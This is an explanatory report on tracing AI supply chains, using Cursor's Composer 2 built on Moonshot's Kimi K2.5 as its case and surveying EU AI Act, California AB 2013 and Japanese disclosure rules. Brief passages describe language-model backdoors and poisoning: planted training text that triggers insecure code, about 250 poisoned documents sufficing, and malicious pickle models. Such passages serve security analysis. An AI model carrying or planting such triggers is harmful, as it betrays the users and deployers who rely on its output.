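# How demands to trace AI models and their training data reshape the AI supply chain

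## What is an AI supply chain, and what does it mean to trace one?

An AI supply chain is the set of companies, models, datasets and services that contribute to a finished AI product. One company may train a large general model and another adapt it to a task such as writing software, while others supply the data, rent out the computers or sell the result. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) notes that organizations no longer develop most modern AI systems entirely in-house. Tracing a supply chain means establishing which models and datasets a product came from, who changed them, and on what terms each passed from one company to the next. Buyers and governments increasingly ask for this information, but it can be hard to get because the seller may not have it or may prefer not to share it.

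### The case of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor (legal name Anysphere), which makes AI tools for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 as its own. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*, Cursor credited much of the improvement to its first run of continued pretraining. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text, so Composer 2 must have started from another model, which Cursor did not name.

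VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer who goes by Fynn found the name of the base model within hours. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that sits between an application and its server, and read the requests Cursor sent. They contained the model's identifier, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Its developer is Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model, Composer 1.5. Fynn guessed that the missing block in Composer 2 was an oversight, and Cursor soon added one. If Cursor had done so before launch, outsiders might have needed much longer to identify the base model.

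Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi from the start. Accounts differ on who discovered the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own staff, while the congressional committees that later investigated Cursor credit an outside developer, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).

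Robinson also said that about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 (the calculation used to train it) went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* gives the same figure. The Decoder instead reports a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower quantity. If the figure refers to total compute, Cursor used roughly three times as much on the model as Moonshot had. The figure comes from Cursor, and it measures only how much calculation each stage used. Most of a model's general ability can come from the stage that used less. Compute shares also matter in law, because the European Union uses one to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties.

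Cursor had a license to use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a public statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership". However, VentureBeat notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT license, and that Cursor may not have initially met its requirement to credit the base model.

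Later in March, Cursor's research team (2026) openly named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* and explained the choice. The team had compared candidates on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. Rush thanked the Kimi team and Fireworks in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company's post about the paper. VentureBeat explained the earlier silence by noting that investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion as a research company and that a Chinese base was politically awkward, which is a plausible inference about motive by a journalist.

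### The companies in the chain

Seven roles recur in AI supply chains, and most of them appear in this one case.

| Role | What a company in this role does | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Collects, labels or licenses the material that trains a model | Neither Moonshot's nor Cursor's suppliers are publicly known |
| Base-model developer | Trains the model that others adapt | Moonshot AI |
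| Hub | Stores models and datasets for others to download | No known part; Cursor went through Fireworks |
| Fine-tuner | Trains an existing model further | Cursor |
| Host | Runs models on its computers and sells access | Fireworks AI |
| Integrator | Builds a model into a product | Cursor |
| Deployer | Uses the product in its own work | Businesses whose programmers use Cursor |

Intermediaries are the companies between the base-model developer and the deployer. Data suppliers also count as intermediaries, though some supply data at the very start of the chain. An integrated provider controls several stages itself, such as data, base model, adaptation, hosting and product. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) use broader categories in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, with one group for all AI services in the middle of the chain and another for the chipmakers and cloud companies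 that support all the others. They note that the large cloud companies often supply the middle services too.

Companies seldom keep to one role. Cursor fine-tunes and integrates models, and for other features it has bought access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with which it also competes. Fireworks provided hosting and also the platform on which Cursor ran reinforcement learning, a part of training. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, Constantin reports. One of them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash told the same investigators that it had 25 families of Chinese models in real use, counting only families that had cost at least $5,000 to run. A deployer that wants to list its models first has to decide which uses are too small to include.

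### Lineage and provenance

A trace combines two records. Model lineage is the record of which models a model descends from, who derived it, and by what steps. Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, what rights apply to it, and how it was changed.

A company can disclose which model it built on without disclosing the data it added. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 and this time named the parent model, saying it had started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, or saved copy, as Composer 2. It put 85 percent of the compute into its own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. For Composer 2, Cursor's researchers had described the data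 only as a "code-dominated data mix".

A developer can also know where its data came from without knowing where its model came from. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues describe a healthcare app that summarizes doctors' visits. One organization supplies a language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data. If the developer bought the model from a reseller that sold it under its own brand, the developer could document every patient record and the consent behind it and still not know who built the model.

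Developers can release a model's weights without the code and training data that would help others trace how it was made. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls such models open-weight, and calls a model fully open-source only if its developer releases all three. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2 come closer to fully open-source because, according to VentureBeat, Nvidia published their training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes along with the weights.

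In practice, a company has to trace a model's lineage before it can complete the provenance record for its training data. A fine-tuned model is also shaped by the data used to train its parent and earlier ancestors, so documenting its own datasets carefully is not enough if the company doesn't know which models those are.

### How one model descends from another

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. The child model starts with an exact copy of the parent's parameters, which training then changes. For Composer 2, Cursor's researchers first continued the pretraining on code, mostly in passages of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and then in passages of up to 256,000. Next, they briefly trained the model on selected coding tasks. Finally, they used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted realistic programming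 jobs inside a copy of the Cursor environment and training reinforced whatever scored well.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models directly, usually by averaging them. If two models have parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, an equal merge is $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B)$, position by position. The models must have the same shape, and merging tends to work only when they started from the same base model. The merged model has at least two parents, and the merge itself uses no training data, so a record of datasets alone would miss it.

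Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different design from the teacher, and its developer needs only enough of the teacher's outputs, not its parameters. This makes distillation the easiest way of deriving one model from another to leave undeclared. It also makes the records of training data and model ancestry overlap, because the teacher's outputs are training data and the teacher is an ancestor.

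The Composer 2 chain may contain an undeclared step of this sort. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* described Moonshot as one of the companies "publicly implicated" in large-scale distillation of American models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), White House officials said in July that Moonshot had developed a later model, Kimi K3, by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. Neither allegation shows that Kimi K2.5 itself descends from an American model. If it does, Cursor's disclosure omits one of Composer 2's ancestors, and Cursor may have no way of knowing.

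### The chain as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues model a supply chain as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node in $V$ is a component, which in their paper means a model or a dataset. Each edge in $E$ points from one component to another made from it. A component's parents are the nodes with edges pointing directly to it. Its ancestors are all the nodes with a path to it, and it is a descendant of each of them.

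Write $K$ for Kimi K2.5, $D_K$ for the data Moonshot trained it on, $C$ for Composer 2 and $D_C$ for the data Cursor added. The arrows are then

$$D_K \to K \to C \leftarrow D_C.$$

Composer 2 has two parents, $K$ and $D_C$, and one more distant ancestor, $D_K$. Cursor went back to the original checkpoint to build Composer 2.5, so that model has its own arrow from $K$ and is Composer 2's sibling.

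Suppose someone planted text in $D_K$ that makes a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Kimi K2.5, both Composer models and every product containing them would be suspect. If the text were in $D_C$ instead, Kimi K2.5 would be unaffected, Composer 2 would be suspect, and Composer 2.5 would be suspect only if Cursor had reused the data. An investigator can follow the arrows backward from a faulty product to list possible causes, or forward from a faulty component to find whom to warn.

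A license term passes down the chain the same way. If Moonshot's license obliges those who adapt Kimi K2.5 to credit it, that duty applies to both Composer models, whatever share of the compute Cursor supplied. Further training does not remove a license term, but it might remove a flaw, and experiments have given no simple rule for when it does. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied base models that a developer had trained to meet a fairness condition, and found that a fine-tuner could undo the condition by sacrificing some of its other goals. An arrow in the graph therefore means that a defect could have been passed on, and somebody still has to test whether it was.

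The graph is easy to draw when everyone cooperates, but much harder to recover from the finished model, because the components blend together. *AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins and colleagues, describes them as "much like a blended soup". In the paper's formal terms, different sets of ancestors and training steps can produce a model with the same behavior, so behavior alone may not identify the ancestors. Tests of ancestry get around this problem with mixed success.

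A company in the chain usually knows a component's parents and perhaps its grandparents, but there may be earlier links nobody has told it about. In the graph above, $D_K$ and $D_C$ could easily contain the same public code. Cursor's researchers warn that public benchmarks often leak into training data and inflate scores. A fine-tuner that cannot inspect $D_K$ cannot rule out such leakage for its own model, which is one reason the researchers built a private benchmark from their engineers' work sessions.

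Passing information down the chain helps less than one might hope. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues analyze a case where the last company must explain its product's decisions but has only its suppliers' explanations of their own models to work from. For a straight chain of $d$ models they prove that the expected squared error at the end, $e_1$, obeys

$$e_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1} e_d + C_4 \sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1},$$

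where $e_d$ is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are constants that depend on how noisy each company's explanation is. When $C_3$ exceeds one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Simulations with small neural networks showed the same direction: the explanations drifted further from the truth as chains grew longer and as each model had more parents. These are explanations of individual decisions, which companies have to estimate. A lineage record is a list of names and steps that a company can copy exactly, so the theorem does not carry over to it. What can go wrong there is omission, and one silent company is enough to cut the list short.

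Cycles also make tracing harder. People publish text written with a model, and a developer collects that text to train the model's next version. A record can avoid the loop by giving each version its own node, but someone still has to notice where the text came from. Open models limit forward tracing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls it "inherently hard" to measure how widely people have adopted an open model, since they can run it on their own machines and don't have to report it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in the joint report on its investigation of Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash, describes the same problem with models that a user can download once, adapt, rename and pass on inside other products.

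### What tracing might do to the industry

Demands for tracing could change who does business in this chain in three ways, all of which are still predictions.

Integrated providers might gain an advantage from demands for tracing. A company that made its own data, base model and product already has the records or can order its staff to produce them, whereas a fine-tuner must ask other firms, which may refuse. SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, put a product and a model developer under one owner, but the case cannot show that tracing drove the deal. Cursor (2026) gave access to computing power for training better and cheaper models as its reason, and its announcement does not mention tracing. The purchase closed on August 14, after SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first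 built with Cursor's help*. In November 2026 the House committees wrote that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, though Constantin notes that it had made no decision and set no timetable.

Intermediaries might disappear, because each would have to keep records of its own work and get records from its suppliers, and a small firm would spread that cost over few sales. Buyers might also decide that a shorter chain is easier to defend. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost at once, so some suppliers could do little to keep a worried customer. But a good intermediary could sell the paperwork as part of its service, and Fireworks already supplied Cursor with licensed access to Kimi.

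The demand for tracing could also create work for certifiers, outside bodies that verify claims about a product or company. Most buyers will never intercept their vendor's network traffic, and doing so worked in the Composer 2 case only because of a slip. A certifier would need access that Fynn did not have, to training logs and contracts at several companies, some of them in countries whose governments are on poor terms with each other. Direct measurements of these effects in AI markets are scarce. Drug and food companies have followed tracing rules for much longer, and their experience is the closest available evidence.

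## What do laws require each company in the chain to disclose?

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require AI companies to disclose what data trained their models. Neither requires a company to publicly list every model its product descends from, although the EU rules can require a company to name the model it modified. In the EU, the duties fall mainly on the company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market, so data suppliers, hubs and most fine-tuners have nothing to publish. California's law requires less detail but covers many more fine-tuners. Japan relies on a voluntary code.

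### Which companies the EU rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. Developers can't easily check a model against that definition, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a numerical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. A model that passes the test but can do only one narrow job isn't covered by the rules, and the Commission gives the example of a speech transcriber whose training took $10^{24}$ FLOP.

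The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The model's provider must then also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be located anywhere. Placing a model on the market includes offering it as a download, through a chatbot or phone app, or as paid access for other companies' software. A developer that uploads a model to a hub remains its provider, and the hub does not become one. If a contractor builds a model for a company that then markets it, the provider is that company, not the contractor. An integrator becomes the provider of a model it had no part in training if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and the integrator sells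 a product containing the model there anyway.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of July 27, 2026) with the Commission's answers to common questions about its guidelines.

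| Duty | Who receives the result | What it covers | Do open-source models escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, on request | Architecture, training and testing, data, computing resources, energy use, evaluation results | Yes, unless they carry systemic risk |
| Information for downstream companies | Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data | Yes, unless they carry systemic risk |
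| Copyright policy | Nobody in particular; the provider has to apply it | How the provider complies with EU copyright law | No |
| Training-data summary | The public | The main sources of the training data, on a fixed template | No |

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, a duty that open-source models escape on the same terms.

The copyright policy exists because EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. A provider must find and honor those reservations, using up-to-date technology.

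Of the disclosures required by Article 53 of the EU AI Act, only the information for downstream companies passes from supplier to customer. It includes the provenance of the training data, and providers must supply it without waiting for a request. However, Article 53 also protects trade secrets, which gives providers grounds for withholding some of it. The information is meant for companies that build AI systems. A bank whose programmers merely use Cursor has no claim to it under Article 53 and can read only what the provider publishes.

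A downstream company that gets no information from its supplier can complain to the AI Office. The Office opened a channel for such reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### What the public summary contains

Providers have to use the European Commission's template for the summary. According to the Commission's guide, the template has a general part, a list of data sources and a part on processing. The general part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges. The part on processing covers matters such as how the provider removed illegal content.

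The list of sources separates public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, data from users and synthetic data (data generated by a model). Providers must name every large public dataset. For scraped pages, they must name the crawlers (the programs that collected them), give the period of collection, describe the content and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also disclose whether they trained on people's interactions with their products. In distillation, the teacher model's outputs would count as synthetic data.

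Providers can give much less detail about other data sources. They have to disclose less about licensed data, for instance, according to Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*. The Commission varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets. The Act says that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", as quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but not which articles ended up in the training data. The owner of a small site might not learn whether the developer had scraped it at all.

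The provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change the summary. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish. They may leave gaps where records no longer exist or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but they must disclose and explain those gaps.

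### What open-source models escape

The European Commission requires an exempt model to have a license that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A license does not qualify if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate license above a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only through its own paid or ad-supported platform, but it may sell optional support. Moonshot's requirement that users credit Kimi K2.5 would probably not disqualify its license, since the Commission accepts terms that require attribution.

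Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the Commission notes, releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its data. Fine-tuners often start from open models and could use a private file on the provenance of the data, but developers of exempt models do not have to provide one. Fine-tuners of these models have only the public summary and whatever else the developer chose to release.

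### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognizes that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes that model's provider. The Commission's answer is that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses compute. A downstream modifier normally becomes a provider if

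$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} > \frac{1}{3},$$

where $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the compute that trained the original model and $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the compute that the modifier added. If the modifier supplied a share $s$ of the combined total, the ratio is $s/(1-s)$, which passes one third when $s$ passes one quarter.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat large and small models alike. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

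$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. Fine-tuning usually leaves $P$ unchanged, so it cancels out, and the ratio becomes $D_{\text{mod}}/D_{\text{orig}}$. A modifier therefore crosses the line when it trains on more than about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The shortcut works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts.

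A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute is expected to estimate it if it can. One method uses the number of parameters and training tokens. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Another method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the percentage of that speed they reached. A model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, running at 50 percent of that speed, used about $10^{23}$ FLOP. An estimate is acceptable if the company believes it is accurate to within 30 percent.

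If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the figure, fixed thresholds apply:

- If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.
- For any other general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$.

Some explainers give a lower threshold for general-purpose models because they rely on the Commission's working paper from earlier in 2025. That paper set the threshold at $10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of the final number, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

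The fixed thresholds can be harsh on a fine-tuner whose supplier won't disclose how much compute it used to train the original model. Suppose that model took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and does not carry systemic risk. A fine-tuner that knows this can use up to $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP before it becomes a provider. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, its limit is 90 times lower. This rule does not penalize the developer for withholding the figure, while a fine-tuner that exceeds the lower limit takes on the paperwork.

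A company whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only that modification. Its technical file and its information for downstream companies describe what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. If it builds on a model already on the EU market, its summary should also refer clearly to the original model and that model's summary. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring public model lineage, and fine-tuners below the threshold don't have to do it. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk and becomes the provider of the result must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

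These rules apply only to companies that modify a model independently of its provider. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, and it counts any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Moonshot could therefore spend ten times the original compute on further training of one of its models without creating a new model, though it would have to keep the existing documents up to date. A customer that did the same work independently would become the provider of a new model. When a company fine-tunes a model that stays on its developer's servers, it is less clear who modified it. The Commission decides such cases individually, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

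The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, eight months before Composer 2 appeared. It expected few modifiers to meet the criterion at that time and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Composer 2 under the one-third rule

By Cursor's account, its own training used about three quarters of Composer 2's compute. The ratio is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3,$$

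which is nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, where Cursor's share was 85 percent, the ratio is about 5.7, or 17 times the threshold. On these figures Cursor would be the provider of both models.

The result for Composer 2 depends on a figure that Cursor has not broken down, but would hold despite fairly large errors in it. Even if the three quarters are a share of pretraining alone, as The Decoder reported, the ratio would still be at least one third unless the rest of Moonshot's training used more than eight times as much compute as its pretraining.

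Which of Cursor's compute counts depends on whether the original model carries systemic risk. If it doesn't, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which may exclude the compute that ran Composer 2's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. Even so, Cursor stays above the threshold if all of Moonshot's compute counts and more than a ninth of its own does. If the original model does carry systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader count that includes compute used to generate private training data.

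Composer 2 could also fall into the systemic-risk category, because the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the total for a new model built on them. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2's total would be four times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, so it would pass the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. Cursor disclosed only shares of compute, not amounts, which isn't enough to tell whether Composer 2 passes the threshold.

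Two legal points are also open. Cursor could argue that Composer 2, which specializes in code, is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, but this argument looks weak because the Commission counts code as text and Composer 2 started from a general model. The one-third rule is only an indicator, so Cursor could also argue that its training did not change the model significantly, although it marketed Composer 2 on its improvements.

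Suppose Cursor is the provider. Its public summary would describe $D_C$, the data it added, and refer readers to Moonshot's summary for $D_K$, the base model's training data. Moonshot's summary may not exist. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, August 2026) reported finding a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Cursor could therefore meet its own duties in full and its customers still wouldn't know what data the base model was trained on.

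### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which simplifies their dealings with the regulator. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and may get more requests for information.

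Many providers had published little when the powers took effect. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by August 7 and judged that 20 models lacked one, not counting older models whose deadline is in 2027. It graded most summaries C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it scraped, even though the template requires a list of domains. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The group also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The grades are the group's own judgments, and it may have missed some summaries, since it found several only by accident. The missing domain lists are easier to verify than the grades, and they matter most to rightsholders.

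The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

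Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form and also developers that had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. That number is therefore not a count of missing summaries.

News reports differ on which of these requests were formal. Euractiv does not say whether the copyright questions were. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news site's report that draws on the Italian agency ANSA, says the whole group received formal requests. Most likely, the August copyright questions were formal too, and only the earlier round was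 informal. The Commission has not named the recipients.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a formal request can expect a second, and risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking questions, this time of OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the Commission to move on to model evaluations and fines where necessary, and to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute.

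### High-risk systems

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, reach further along the chain than Article 53. The provider of a high-risk system must keep a technical file that covers any pre-trained models it took from other companies, how it used or changed them, and where its training data came from. The file is for regulators, but the provider needs its suppliers' help to complete it.

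The AI Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Omnibus left the Act's transparency rules for AI-generated content largely on schedule. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and the makers of systems that generate text, images or audio have had to mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. The marks show that a machine produced the content but don't have to show which model did, so they add little to a record of lineage.

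### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, free or paid, if their developers released or substantially modified them in 2022 or later. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its own website, with 12 items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
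3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed the data, and why
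10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Several of the disclosures on the list in California's AB 2013 need only a yes or no. The EU template requires more detail about web scraping, since AB 2013 does not require companies to list domains or crawlers. AB 2013 is more direct about ownership and licensing.

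AB 2013 covers fine-tuners regardless of how much compute they use. It defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and substantial modification includes retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. If Cursor had used a hundredth of Moonshot's compute on Composer 2, it would have been far below the EU threshold, but AB 2013 could still have applied. The law has no exemption for open-source developers and excludes only systems whose sole purpose is security, the operation of aircraft, or national defense work for a federal agency.

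AB 2013 does little to reveal which models a product was built from. The 12 items it lists do not include the name of the base model, and a company that discloses synthetic data does not have to say which model produced it. The law covers data "used by the developer", so a fine-tuner can reasonably argue that it has to describe only the data it added. In that case, a customer could read a complete AB 2013 summary for Composer 2 without learning that its base model is Kimi.

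The statute sets no penalty and names no enforcer. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can also sue under that law if they have lost money or property, but a reader of a vague data summary would find such a loss hard to show.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It has since joined the same corporate group as Cursor. The company argued that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. *The AI Training Data Disclosure Act*, an anonymous web article, explains one version of the last argument. Courts can treat a regulation as a taking of property after weighing the economic harm, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether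 the owner could reasonably have expected to be free of such rules. The article doubts that xAI can succeed, since California has long required companies to disclose things like the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. That comparison helps the state only if a dataset summary is more like an ingredient label than a recipe. Since most of the 12 items allow general answers, it probably is.

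In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend AB 2013 while the case went on, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI has meanwhile published a data summary for Grok under the EU rules, and the AI Accountability Lab included that summary in its review.

### Japan's voluntary code

Japan's code of August 2026 on generative AI and intellectual property is not binding. The draft that the government published for comment in December 2025 took a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company either follows a principle or says publicly why it doesn't. Under the draft, developers would publish an outline of their models and training data. They would also tell rightsholders preparing legal action, on request, whether particular web pages had been in the training data. An EU summary doesn't provide that information because it identifies domains, not individual pages. But a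 company that refuses to answer in Japan risks only criticism, whereas the EU can fine a provider that doesn't publish its summary.

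## What do buyers demand beyond the law?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 makes a company list every model behind its product, so buyers who want that information have to get it from their suppliers. Most of their questions are about copyright, security, a model's country of origin, or traits it may have inherited from a parent model. The US government has gone furthest. The Pentagon excluded one American developer's models from its systems, and a federal purchasing agency drafted a ban on foreign AI before settling for weaker terms. Private buyers also ask, but there is much less evidence that they turn down products whose origins they can't trace.

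### Why buyers ask

Copyright worries buyers because a model may contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court held that the copies inside the models' parameters were infringing. On that reasoning, a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers may hold infringing copies too, though the court ruled only on the developer. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had found that the company's image generator did not store copies of Getty's photographs. Buyers that can't predict which view will prevail may want to know what data went into a model, or settle for an indemnity, the seller's promise to cover any claim.

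A downloaded model can also attack the computer that loads it. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Many models there came as pickle files, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. One malicious model used this to give an outsider remote control of the user's machine.

Buyers can avoid that trick by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers, but the numbers can still hide a flaw. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Anyone who can post 250 web pages might therefore have a chance of tampering with a model, so security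 teams have a reason to ask about its training data as well as its file format.

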